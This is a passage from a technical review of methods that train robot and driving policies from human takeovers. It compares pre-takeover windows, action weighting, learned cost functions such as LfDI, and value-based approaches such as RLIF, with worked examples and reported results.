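B is the threshold between good enough and bad. Its value is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. A factor λ determines how much the human's actions count relative to the timing of the takeover, and they set it to 1. After each round of driving, the program adds the new recordings to the old ones and refits the cost function.

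Suppose the drifting car can steer left, right or straight, and the window is 15 actions long. At step 50, inside the window, the current cost of holding the wheel straight is −0.4. The penalty is 0.4, and training raises the cost. At step 62 the human steers left. If the costs are 0.5 for left, 0.2 for straight and 0.9 for right, the penalty is 0.3, because left should have a lower cost than straight but its cost is 0.3 higher. Both updates are useful. The wrong turn at step 40 has a cost of 0.3 and lies outside the window. The penalty is again 0.3, but this time training lowers the cost of the action that caused the trouble.

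A literal implementation of the table should include a small margin around the threshold. Without it, a cost function that equals B everywhere incurs no penalty, even though it assigns good and bad actions the same cost.

The method also works when the supervisor has only a stop button, since the first two rows of the table need no human actions. Spencer and colleagues prove that, with suitable training, the method finds a policy whose penalty is close to the lowest achievable in the situations that policy creates. HG-DAgger, which copies only the human's actions, has no such guarantee of avoiding takeovers. However, the proof takes the labels as given, so if the supervisor is late and the window is short, a policy can satisfy the labels almost perfectly and still make the wrong turn.

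Their window was also 15 steps long, but they based it on the length of the car's planned paths. Their one-tenth-scale car chose among 64 short paths, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long, carried out the first step of the chosen path, and then chose again. A poor choice typically led to a bad state about 15 steps later, and the supervisor's reaction time was usually much shorter than that. A policy that outputs one steering angle at a time has no planned path whose length could set the window.

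With a human supervising the real model car on a sharp right turn, the results were mixed:

| Method | Steps before it consistently avoided collisions | Steps driven by the human | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 560 | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1,120 | 311 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half the driving, but it weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to its training data, which were mostly abrupt recoveries. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning also needed less data than HG-DAgger. The real-car test covered one turn, so it is better evidence for smoother driving than for faster learning.

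In another experiment, which used a racing game, the supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, so some bad states got the label "good" and some good states the label "bad". Expert Intervention Learning improved quickly at first, then plateaued. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, but HG-DAgger, which doesn't use good/bad labels, also plateaued.

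### Discarding the actions in the window

Sirius takes a milder approach. It trains the policy by behaviour cloning but gives each recorded step a weight w, so that the program maximises the average of w · log π(a | s). The weight depends on which of four classes the step belongs to: full human demonstrations, human actions during a takeover, robot actions in the pre-takeover window, and all other robot actions. For class c,

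w = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the recorded steps in that class and P\*(c) is the share the engineer wants it to have in training.

Liu and colleagues raised takeover data to half of the total and set the window's share to zero. Demonstrations kept their actual share, and the robot's other actions got whatever was left. With an invented set of 10,000 steps, the weights work out as follows:

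| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-takeover window | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

A takeover step therefore counts almost 11 times as much as an ordinary robot step. If demonstrations make up more than half of the data, as they can in an early round, the shares add up to more than 100%. Ai and colleagues avoided this in their version by capping demonstrations at 50%. The formula can also reduce the weight of actions in the window. A target share of 2.5% for the window would give them a weight of 0.5.

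Over three rounds of training, Sirius did better than the earlier methods on two simulated tasks and two real ones. Liu and colleagues report a gain in success rate of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The real-robot figure comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each resulting policy.

To test whether the window helped, Liu and colleagues trained a version that treated the pre-takeover actions like any other robot actions. It did worse in simulation, as did versions without the special weight for takeovers or for demonstrations. Success peaked when the share of takeover data was about one half. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the training data. These tests support having a window, but they compare 15 actions only with none, so they do not show that 15 is better than 10 or 40.

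With a 15-action window, the drifting car's wrong turn would stay in the training data as an ordinary robot action with a weight of 0.46, and the policy would learn to copy it.

### Why discarding is safer than penalising

When a good action falls inside the window, discarding it does less damage than training the policy against it. Suppose a policy correctly brakes for a stopped lorry, but nervous supervisors often take over at that moment. The recordings contain 20 examples of this braking, and 12 of them fall inside a window. If the program discards those 12, eight remain, and the policy still learns to brake. If the program instead clones with a weight of −1 for actions inside the window and 1 for the rest, the weights for braking add up to 8 − 12 = −4, and training pushes the policy away from braking.

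When an action has a negative weight, the program can also keep improving its score by making that action ever less likely, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. This can interfere with everything else the program should be learning.

The penalties in Expert Intervention Learning don't have this problem, because they reach zero once the cost is on the correct side of the threshold. But when the same action has conflicting labels, the more common label prevails, so braking for the lorry is still labelled bad. Majority voting also requires the window to be longer than the median delay, which is 1.84 seconds under the illustrative curve. If the car makes the same wrong turn on many drives, the turn is labelled bad only if it falls inside the window on more than half of them. With a window of 1.5 seconds, 65% of the wrong turns would count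 as good driving.

This calculation assumes a cost function flexible enough to score each situation separately. Spencer and colleagues used a very simple one on the model car, made up of a constant and four measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They report that a badly chosen window gradually reduced performance to about the level of HG-DAgger, a milder failure than the lorry example. A large neural network could fit the wrong labels more closely.

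Liu and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner that penalised the window, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each step of a takeover and −0.25 for each pre-takeover step. It did worse than Sirius on the same recordings. However, the two methods used different learning algorithms as well as treating the window differently. Liu and colleagues think the reinforcement learner struggled to estimate future rewards because every recorded run, with a human there to help, ended in success.

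The low share of decisive mistakes among marked actions also matters less when those actions are discarded than when they are penalised. In the car's 30-action window, 21 actions are steps of drift during which the policy failed to correct its course, and it should not copy those either. The only real loss is the eight steps before the mistake. Penalising would do more harm, because in the first steps of the drift the car is only a few centimetres off centre and nearly straight. A learned cost function could easily fail to distinguish those steps from normal driving, and so penalise holding the wheel straight.

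If the actions before a takeover are discarded, the policy learns nothing from the mistake. Suppose that 1,000 recorded actions near the centre of the lane include ten wrong turns, each followed by a takeover. A policy that copied this mixture exactly would turn wrongly 1% of the time. Discarding a 2-second window before each takeover removes about six of the ten wrong turns, along with some good driving, and the rate falls to around 0.5%. The policy still learns the wrong turn from the remaining examples, and nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. A correct penalty could lower the rate further.

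Discarding the window also removes the robot's own attempts at the hardest parts of a task, because people tend to take over there. Some of those attempts may have been going well. The program then depends on demonstrations and takeovers to learn what to do in those parts.

### What to assume about everything outside the window

Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning both treat robot actions outside the window as acceptable. Sirius copies them at a reduced weight, and Expert Intervention Learning labels them as good enough. Zhu and colleagues object that unsafe actions can also occur in runs without a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık make a weaker assumption. In their model, the absence of a takeover makes it more likely, but not certain, that an action was acceptable.

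An engineer can reduce the risk by leaving a gap between the actions labeled bad and those labeled good. For instance, Expert Intervention Learning could label the last 2 seconds before a takeover as bad, ignore the 2 seconds before that, and label only earlier actions as good. Under the illustrative curve, 57% of mistakes would then get the correct label, 39% would get none, and 4% would be labeled good. The car's wrong turn, 2.2 seconds before the takeover, would fall in the gap. The innocent actions in the last 2 seconds would still be labeled bad.

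Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, went further and kept all the robot's actions, including those just before a takeover. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, has only two classes: half of each training batch comes from steps that a human controlled during a takeover, and half from all other steps. With the 10,000 steps in the example, takeovers would again have a weight of 5, and every other step a weight of 0.56. The pre-takeover window would make up 2.8% of training, and the share of demonstrations would fall from 20% to 11%. Sirius weights both the window and the demonstrations differently, so it is uncertain whether its advantage over Intervention Weighted Regression comes from the window alone.

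Mandlekar and colleagues kept the robot's actions to stop the policy from changing too much between rounds. A policy trained only on human actions may behave quite differently from the one the human corrected, and so make new mistakes in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. A policy that behaves like the previous one is more likely to return to situations where the human has given corrections.

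Mandlekar and colleagues tested this with people who supervised a simulated robot arm through a web browser and steered it with a smartphone. When the arm had to thread a rod through a ring, Intervention Weighted Regression succeeded in 87.3% of trials and HG-DAgger in 75.3%. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, the figures were 87.5% and 69.6%. Each method was trained on recordings collected while using it, so better recordings could explain part of the gap. When they trained both methods on the HG-DAgger recordings, Intervention Weighted Regression still did better, succeeding in 87.3% of threading trials and 85.6% of coffee trials. In these tasks, copying some mistakes evidently did less harm than discarding all of the robot's own behaviour.

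Ai and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They compared several ways of using corrections on two simulated tasks, over four rounds of 25 runs each. A person decided when to take over, and a program then carried out the corrective movement.

| Training data | Fetching a radio from a fridge | Moving strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| All recorded actions, without reweighting | 88.0% | 10.8% |
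| Sirius weighting | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |

In the strawberry task, adding all of the robot's own actions cut success from 53.2% to 0.4% after the first round. Ai and colleagues think the policy learned to copy its own poor behaviour. In the fridge task, which used a large robot model already trained on other data, the same choice did almost no harm.

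Sirius weighting did much better than copying everything in the strawberry task, but it also increased the share of takeover data, so the window may not explain the improvement. In the fridge task it did worse than copying everything. Its strawberry results also fell from 78.8% after the second round to 37.6% after the third, then returned to 78.8% after the fourth. When results vary this much, one series of training runs is not enough to rank the methods with confidence, and corrections were again collected separately for each method. The studies by Mandlekar and colleagues and by Ai and colleagues also differ in their tasks, policies and amounts of data, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. An engineer with a new robot would benefit from training once with the robot's own actions and once without them before adjusting the window length.

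Ai and colleagues chose HG-DAgger for their real robots, which then succeeded in at least 92% of trials on each of six tasks. HG-DAgger in effect uses a window that covers everything the agent did on its own. This excludes the car's wrong turn however late the takeover comes, but it also excludes the 40 steps of good driving before the turn and gives the policy no sign that step 40 differed from the rest.

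## Learning which actions in a long window were at fault

A window long enough to contain the cause of a late takeover also contains many harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Expert Intervention Learning on late takeovers in simulated driving. The method labels the steps before a takeover as bad, and it did poorly when they applied that label to all 30 steps before each takeover. It also did poorly when they used a short window and labelled every step outside it as good, presumably because many mistakes were then labelled as good driving.

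Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) keeps the long window but doesn't label its individual steps. A program compares the whole window with other stretches of driving to identify which actions could explain why only that window led to a takeover.

### The threshold and the four grades

LfDI assumes that every action a in a state s has a true cost c\*(s, a), which the supervisor can sense but never writes down. At each step t, the supervisor adds up the recent costs,

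C\* = c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t),

and takes over if the total exceeds the intervention threshold α. With w = 30, a takeover at step 35 means that the costs from step 5 to step 35 added up to more than α.

Suppose the drifting car's wrong turn at step 40 incurs a penalty of 0.5 and each step of drift after it adds 0.05. The total penalty first exceeds 1.5 at step 61, so a supervisor with that threshold takes over at step 62. A more attentive supervisor with a threshold of 1 would take over at step 52.

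The recording does not show the threshold, so the supervisor gives a grade after each takeover, and the program uses the grade as α:

| Grade | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation |
| 2 | The agent will crash within 10 steps if nobody steps in, has slowed down substantially, or has missed a clear chance to complete the task |
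| 3 | The run will end unless the supervisor acts immediately |
| 4 | The agent has already crashed, or the supervisor has taken control but cannot prevent the run from ending |

The drifting car would probably get a 2 or a 3, depending on what is next to its lane. Zhu and colleagues use only four grades because people are often inaccurate when they give exact numbers. The supervisor can also grade the takeovers after all the driving is over.

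The supervisor also aims for a target threshold during each drive. It starts low, and the experimenters raise it after a fixed number of takeovers to imitate a person who becomes less attentive as the policy improves.

### Comparing a takeover with uneventful driving

Call a stretch of driving *triggered* if the supervisor took over at the end of it, and *untriggered* otherwise. Take a triggered segment i with threshold α_i and an untriggered segment j with threshold α_j. The first must have cost more than α_i, and the second can't have cost more than α_j. If α_i is at least as large as α_j, then

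C\*(i) > α_i ≥ α_j ≥ C\*(j),

so the triggered segment cost more. The program needs only the order of the grades for this, and never has to know how much cost a grade of 3 stands for.

If α_i is smaller than α_j, the comparison doesn't show which segment was worse. A segment that triggered a takeover at grade 1 might have a cost of 1.2, while one that didn't trigger a takeover under a threshold of 3 might have a cost of 0 or 2.9. The program therefore skips such pairs. Without the grades, it could rank them wrongly. For example, if a careful supervisor took over because of a slight wobble in the first week and ignored a larger one in the third, the program would rank the slight wobble as worse.

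Nobody grades a segment without a takeover, so its threshold presumably comes from the target in force at the time. This is a weak point because if the supervisor was more distracted than the target implied, the segment's cost may have exceeded α_j, in which case the inequality doesn't hold.

The two segments can come from different drives, so 2,000 takeovers and 10,000 untriggered segments give up to 20 million pairs to compare, although the supervisor has intervened only 2,000 times.

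### From comparisons to a cost for each action

The program trains a neural network c(s, a) to estimate the cost of a single action. To compare two segments, it adds up the estimates in each to get C(i) and C(j). The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for turning pairwise contests into scores, then gives the probability that segment i costs more:

P(i > j) = e^{C(i)} / (e^{C(i)} + e^{C(j)}).

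Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −ln P(i > j) over the pairs in which i actually had the higher cost. This raises the estimates for actions in the triggered segment and lowers them for actions in the untriggered one. For an action that occurs equally often in both, the two changes cancel out.

A small example shows how the cancelling isolates a mistake. The window is two actions long, all three thresholds are equal, and, for simplicity, an action has the same cost wherever it occurs.

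| Segment | First action | Second action | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Change lane without enough room | Hold speed | Yes |
| B | Brake gently | Change lane without enough room | Yes |
| C | Brake gently | Hold speed | No |

Segment A was worse than segment C. Both include holding speed, so the lane change must be worse than gentle braking. Segment B was also worse than segment C, and both include gentle braking, so the lane change must be worse than holding speed. The lane change is therefore the worst of the three actions, even though no one marked it as a mistake. Labeling whole windows would have marked holding speed as bad in segment A and good in segment C.

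If all the estimates start at 0, the correct answer to each comparison starts with a probability of 50%. One training update with a step size of 0.2 raises the estimate for the lane change to 0.2 and lowers the estimate for each of the other actions to −0.1. Segments A and B then total 0.1 each and segment C totals −0.2, so the probability of each correct answer rises to 57%.

### Fixing the zero and the scale

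More updates would move the estimates further apart without limit. Costs of 2, −1 and −1 give each comparison a probability of 95%, and costs of 4, −2 and −2 give 99.8%. Adding 5 to every estimate doesn't change the probabilities, because both totals in a comparison rise by 10. The comparisons therefore determine neither the scale of the costs nor which action has a cost of zero.

*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that Bradley–Terry scores can be recovered up to an added constant only if the comparisons are *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. LfDI's comparisons do not meet this condition because a triggered segment never loses to an untriggered one.

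Errors in human comparisons would help here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the reward totals, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the comparisons unchanged. If people instead make mistakes more often when two totals are close, in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals how large the differences are. LfDI derives its comparisons from a fixed rule, which produces no such frequencies.

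The missing zero would teach the policy the wrong action, because LfDI trains the policy to minimize the square of the cost. Suppose the estimates rise evenly from −1 for holding the wheel straight to 2 for a sharp turn. The square is smallest a third of the way towards the sharp turn, where the estimate is zero, so the policy would learn to turn a little when it should go straight.

Zhu and colleagues fix both the zero and the scale with a second penalty, the *noisy-expert loss*:

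(c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

Here a\* is the human's action, ε is a random change to it, and ‖ε‖ is the size of that change. If the human steered 4 degrees left and the program tries 7 degrees, the cost in that state should be 3, and the cost of the human's own action should be 0. This penalty applies only to states where a human was driving, while the comparisons also cover states where the agent drove alone. The full loss is the sum of this penalty, the comparison term multiplied by a weight β, and a penalty on large network weights.

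### Training the policy on the costs

Once the cost network is ready, the program trains a new policy π from scratch by minimising

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² + λ‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the policy's network weights and λ sets how strongly the program keeps them small. The middle term is ordinary behaviour cloning, and applies only where a human action a\* exists. The first term applies in every recorded state.

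The first term lets LfDI correct the drifting car at step 40, where HG-DAgger has no human action to copy. If the cost network has learned to assign a high cost to turning right in the middle of a straight lane, training shifts the policy towards a steering angle with a lower cost. But if the costs are too high, the policy becomes overcautious.

### Results in simulated driving

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator in which the agent controls only acceleration and steering. They added traffic and raised the speed limit to make driving harder. In Highway, the car had to drive as far as possible along a four-lane road in 500 steps. In Roundabout, it had to leave at the second exit, and in Intersection, it had to turn left across traffic. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

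They compared LfDI with four other methods. For Expert Intervention Learning, they labelled a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover, which leaves a gap between good and bad driving. One baseline used the noisy-expert loss alone. Another, called human preference learning, added direct human judgements of which of two segments was worse. It got as many judgements as LfDI had takeovers: 2,200 in Highway, 800 in Roundabout and 1,000 in Intersection.

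| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Human preference learning | 513 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noisy-expert loss only | 381 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
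| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

In Highway, the difference is far larger than the variation between measurements. LfDI drove slightly slower than HG-DAgger, at 2.23 simulator units per second compared with 2.34. Expert Intervention Learning drove the fastest of the five, at 2.77, and never finished a run, even with the gap in its labels. Zhu and colleagues think it learned costs that were too optimistic because late takeovers left unsafe actions among the examples it treated as good.

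LfDI's gains are smaller in Roundabout and Intersection than in Highway. In both, its termination rate is about one standard deviation below that of Expert Intervention Learning, the next best method. LfDI completed no more left turns than HG-DAgger. This may be partly because other cars in the simulator sometimes crash into each other and block the junction. Highway also had more than twice as many takeovers to learn from as either of the other tasks, and Zhu and colleagues expect their method to gain most when there are many late takeovers.

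They then changed one part of LfDI at a time in Highway:

| Version of LfDI | Distance | Terminated |
|---|---|---|
| Several cost networks in place of one | 970 | 0.28 |
| Standard | 928 | 0.34 |
| No extra unsupervised drives | 833 | 0.50 |
| Target thresholds used in place of the supervisor's grades | 706 | 0.58 |
| No noisy-expert loss | 381 | 0.99 |

The last row is strong evidence for fixing the zero and the scale. Comparisons alone gave a termination rate of 0.99 and the noisy-expert loss alone gave 0.84, but using both lowered it to 0.34. That run even used several cost networks, which helped in the first row.

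The grades also affect the termination rate. When the program used the planned threshold instead of the one the supervisor reported, the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. This is still lower than with any other method, so rough information about lateness seems much better than none.

Standard LfDI also learned from unsupervised drives, in which every early termination automatically got a grade of 4. HG-DAgger cannot use such drives because they contain no human actions. Without them, LfDI's termination rate was 0.50 (third row), which is fairer to compare with HG-DAgger's 0.85 than the main result is. Being able to learn from unsupervised crashes is still an advantage, at least in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

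### The effect of delay on its own

Zhu and colleagues also used Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped body with too many joints for a person to control. A trained expert policy stood in for the supervisor. Each action's cost was its squared difference from the expert's action, so the experimenters could set the threshold precisely.

This allowed them to measure what delay does to a method that ignores it. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, which differed in how late the takeovers came on average:

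| Delay in the dataset | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3,343 | 323 |
| Average | 3,714 | 310 |
| Low | 4,165 | 194 |

In Humanoid, prompt takeovers led to about 25% more reward than late ones, with the same algorithm and the same amount of expert data. An early takeover showed how to correct an actual error while it was still small. Zhao and colleagues' drawer-opening robot instead learned more from later takeovers, but their expert took over at fixed times, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

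On the high-delay data, with only 150 takeovers, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for human preference learning, 3,587 for the noisy-expert loss alone, 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for Expert Intervention Learning. Its lead over human preference learning is less than half a standard deviation. The set-up also suits LfDI unusually well, because its noisy-expert loss assumes that cost grows with distance from the expert's action, which is how the experimenters defined cost in Humanoid.

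### Actions that always occur together

The lane-change example worked because the lane change appeared once with holding speed and once with gentle braking, and both of those also appeared without the lane change. Suppose instead that the policy accelerates whenever it changes lane without enough room, and at no other time. If the two actions together should cost 3, the comparisons fit equally well whether the lane change costs 3 and the acceleration 0, the reverse, or 1.5 each. More recordings of the same behaviour would not help. Training might produce an even split because it penalises large weights, but that would not be evidence about which action was at fault.

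The drifting car has a version of this problem because its wrong turn always leads to drift. To separate the turn from the drift, the program needs a drive in which the policy turned wrongly and then corrected itself, or one in which the car drifted for another reason, such as a gust of wind. An engineer can create the second kind of drive by starting the car two degrees off course. Human driving in similar states also helps, because the noisy-expert loss then gives each action its own penalty.

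Comparing windows within one drive can shift blame towards the takeover. With w = 30, the triggered window covers steps 31 to 61, and the window one step earlier, which did not trigger a takeover, covers steps 30 to 60. The 30 steps they share cancel out, including the wrong turn at step 40, so the program learns only that step 61 was worse than step 30. The drive has 31 full untriggered windows, ending at steps 30 to 60, and 21 of them contain the wrong turn. Only comparisons with the other ten put any blame on the turn, so comparisons with other, uneventful drives are essential.

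In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) observed that a related method tended to put the blame on late steps. Their program is told only whether a run, or the first part of it, stayed acceptable. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. A step with a factor well below 1 gets the blame. On simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, the blame typically peaked near the step at which the running total passed the limit, although earlier costs had also contributed to the total. Low and colleagues therefore describe their results as useful stand-ins for the true costs and do not claim to recover them. Using these stand-ins kept the average cost within the limit on most tasks. An earlier method, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), also inferred costs from judgements of whole runs,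 but according to Low and colleagues it required the limit to be specified in advance.

A cost network can thus rank segments correctly and still be wrong about the single actions that LfDI's policy learns from. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. They trained networks on comparisons between segments of simulated robot-arm movements, then trained policies with either one score for each whole segment or a separate score for each action. With 500 comparisons, policies trained on whole-segment scores succeeded 78% of the time on average over ten tasks, while those trained on single-action scores succeeded 67% or 63% of the time, depending on the type of network.

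This does not mean LfDI should score whole segments. Taranovic and colleagues took their recordings from policies of different skill, so most segments were fairly good or fairly bad throughout. They acknowledge that their method is less suited to segments of mixed quality. A 30-step window before a takeover is usually mixed, and giving the whole window one weight would bring back the problem with fixed windows.

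### Old mistakes and imperfect rescues

Zhu and colleagues ignore errors older than the window. If the car drifted half as fast, it would reach the edge of its lane about 43 steps after the wrong turn, near step 83. A window covering steps 52 to 82 would start 12 steps after the turn, so the program could attribute the takeover only to the drift.

They also assume that the human's actions carry no penalty, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than a well-trained policy's actions, and worse than people's full demonstrations of the same tasks. Some of the differences from the trained policies were differences in strategy, such as whether to grasp an object from the left or the right. *ROVE* (2026), a method for remotely controlled humanoid robots, also treats takeover recordings as mixed in quality.

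LfDI relies on the assumption in several places. Suppose the supervisor of the drifting car jerks the wheel 10 degrees to the left when 4 would have been enough. Behaviour cloning copies the 10-degree turn, and the noisy-expert loss penalises the better 4-degree turn by 6. If the overcorrection then causes a second takeover soon after the agent gets control back, the human's steps in the window receive no blame, so all of it falls on the agent's few steps.

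### Judging one's own lateness

The grades come from the person who was late, and people can be poor judges of their own delays. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, asked 16 people to respond to a tone and then to a symbol on a screen. When the two came close together, responses to the symbol were 255 milliseconds slower, but the participants' estimates did not reflect the slowdown. Their estimated and actual reaction times to the symbol had an average correlation of only 0.24, compared with 0.70 for the length of the whole trial.

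A supervisor watching several robots could be slow for the same reason without noticing. But 255 milliseconds is less than three steps of the car's 22-step delay, and LfDI doesn't require the supervisor to give a time. Its grades describe how bad the situation had become, which the supervisor can see on the screen. The larger risk may be that two people use the grades differently, with one calling a mistake minor and the other calling it significant.

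Outside raters are an alternative. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) trained people to grade videos of takeovers in five categories, from perfect to uncontrollable. They measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With an early version of the method, kappa was 0.51 after they excluded one careless rater. With a revised version, three new raters reached 0.67 on 66 takeovers, though in six cases their scores differed by more than three points on a ten-point scale.

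These scores would need changes before an engineer could use them as LfDI's grades. They cover the driver's performance after the takeover as well as the danger before it, so a prompt but clumsy rescue can score worse than a late, smooth one. The scores correlated at 0.67 with the strongest sideways acceleration, but at only 0.33 with the time the driver took to brake. Raters for LfDI would need to grade the situation at the moment of the takeover, using video that stops there.

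## Carrying blame back with a value function

A learner can also assign blame to an earlier mistake without using a window. It puts a penalty at the takeover, which the recording marks clearly, and estimates Q-values, which count future penalties as well as immediate ones. The Q-value of the drifting car's wrong turn at step 40 should then include the penalty for the takeover at step 62.

The program learns these values from single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition it performs a *backup*, an update that moves the estimate for one state towards the value of the state that follows it:

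Q(s, a) ← r + γ · V(s′).

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. A single backup carries a penalty back only one step, so the program has to do many of them.

### RLIF: a penalty just before the takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", turns this idea into a simple method. The transition just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0, including those in which the human is driving. All of them go into the training data. The human's corrections can be clumsy, because the program learns mainly from when people step in and doesn't try to copy what they do.

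In the car's recording, the −1 goes to the transition from step 61 to step 62. Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and that no second takeover follows. The first backup at step 61 gives a value of −1. A backup at step 60 then gives 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and so on:

| Step | Policy's action | Value with a discount of 0.99 | Value with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Hold the wheel straight | −1.00 | −1.00 |
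| 60 | Hold the wheel straight | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| 55 | Hold the wheel straight | −0.94 | −0.53 |
| 50 | Hold the wheel straight | −0.90 | −0.31 |
| 40 | Turn wrongly | −0.81 | −0.11 |

RLIF draws random batches of 256 transitions rather than replaying the drive backwards, which would carry the penalty to step 40 in one pass. In a set of 10,000, a given transition comes up about once every 39 updates. The 22 backups from step 61 to step 40 have to happen in order, so the penalty would take about 860 updates to arrive. A neural network could need more updates, because each one moves its estimates only part of the way, or fewer, because it generalises between similar states.

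The discount determines how much of the penalty remains at step 40. With a discount of 0.9, the remaining −0.11 could easily be lost in the error of a network whose estimates are off by 0.1. The discount has to be about 0.97 or higher for at least half of the penalty to remain after 21 steps. Luo and colleagues used 0.99. That suits a two-second delay at ten decisions a second, but one participant in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study waited 10 to 20 seconds. Over the resulting 100 to 200 steps, a discount of 0.99 leaves between 0.37 and 0.13 of the penalty.

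### Which action ends up with the blame

Training changes which action the policy chooses based on the gap between the value of its current action and the value of the best alternative in the same state. Step 61 has the lowest value in the table, but if no action there could still prevent the takeover, they all have a value of −1 and training won't favor any of them.

The location of the gap depends on whether a later action could have saved the situation and on the future behavior assumed in V(s′). An *optimal* value function measures the value of taking the best possible action at every later step, so V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. The value function of the *current policy* measures the value of continuing to act as the policy does now, so V(s′) is the average Q-value of the actions the policy would choose.

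The next table shows the gap at four steps, with a discount of 0.99. In the first case, no action after step 40 can avert the takeover, perhaps because the road is icy. In the second, a firm correction can avert it at any step up to 55.

| Step | No correction possible | Correction possible until step 55, optimal values | Correction possible until step 55, current policy's values |
|---|---|---|---|
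| 40 (wrong turn) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 50 (drift) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 55 (drift) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 61 (drift) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When no correction is possible, the only gap is at step 40. Holding the wheel straight there would have led to an uneventful drive with a value of 0, while the wrong turn has a value of −0.81. From step 41 on, every action leads to the takeover.

When a correction is possible, the optimal value function assigns all the blame to step 55, the last chance to correct. It gives the wrong turn a value of 0 because a perfect driver would still recover from it. This is mathematically sound, since the reward penalises only takeovers, but it doesn't identify the decisive mistake an engineer is looking for.

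Step 40 does receive blame under the current policy's values, because this policy never corrects its drift. Each step from 41 to 55 receives slightly more. RLPD, the learning algorithm that Luo and colleagues used, estimates values of this kind, with a bonus for varied actions.

The blame on step 40 may not last. Once the policy has learned to steer back at step 55, the wrong turn no longer leads to a takeover and its gap closes. If the late correction works nine times out of ten, the gap shrinks from 0.81 to 0.08. The car could then wander to the edge of its lane and return without penalty. To prevent this, an engineer could add a small penalty for being off centre, or ask supervisors to take over when the car weaves. A reward for completing the drive would not help much, and if a human rescued the run, it would be unclear who earned the reward. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online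 RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) credits such outcomes only to what the policy did after the rescue.

### RLIF's results

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with an artificial supervisor. At each step, the supervisor used a previously trained value function to compare the policy's action with its own. If the policy's action was clearly worse, the supervisor took over with a probability of about 95%. It therefore responded to the current action without delay.

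With such prompt takeovers, RLIF could learn from a supervisor who was bad at the task. In one test, a two-legged walking robot learned from an expert that scored about 20, where 100 is the reference score for an optimal policy. RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger reached 12. When takeovers came at random times, RLIF reached only 19 with the same expert, so most of the information must have come from the timing. With an expert that scored about 110, however, RLIF still reached 107 with random takeovers, so good actions in the data can evidently make up for uninformative timing.

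RLIF's performance also depended on the supervisor's judgement. Its score with the weak expert fell from 103 to 34 when the supervisor's value function came from a poor policy.

Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The supervisor in their proof may judge the robot by a reference policy that is better than the supervisor's own driving. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible one by no more than the smaller shortfall of those two policies, plus

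δε / (1 − γ).

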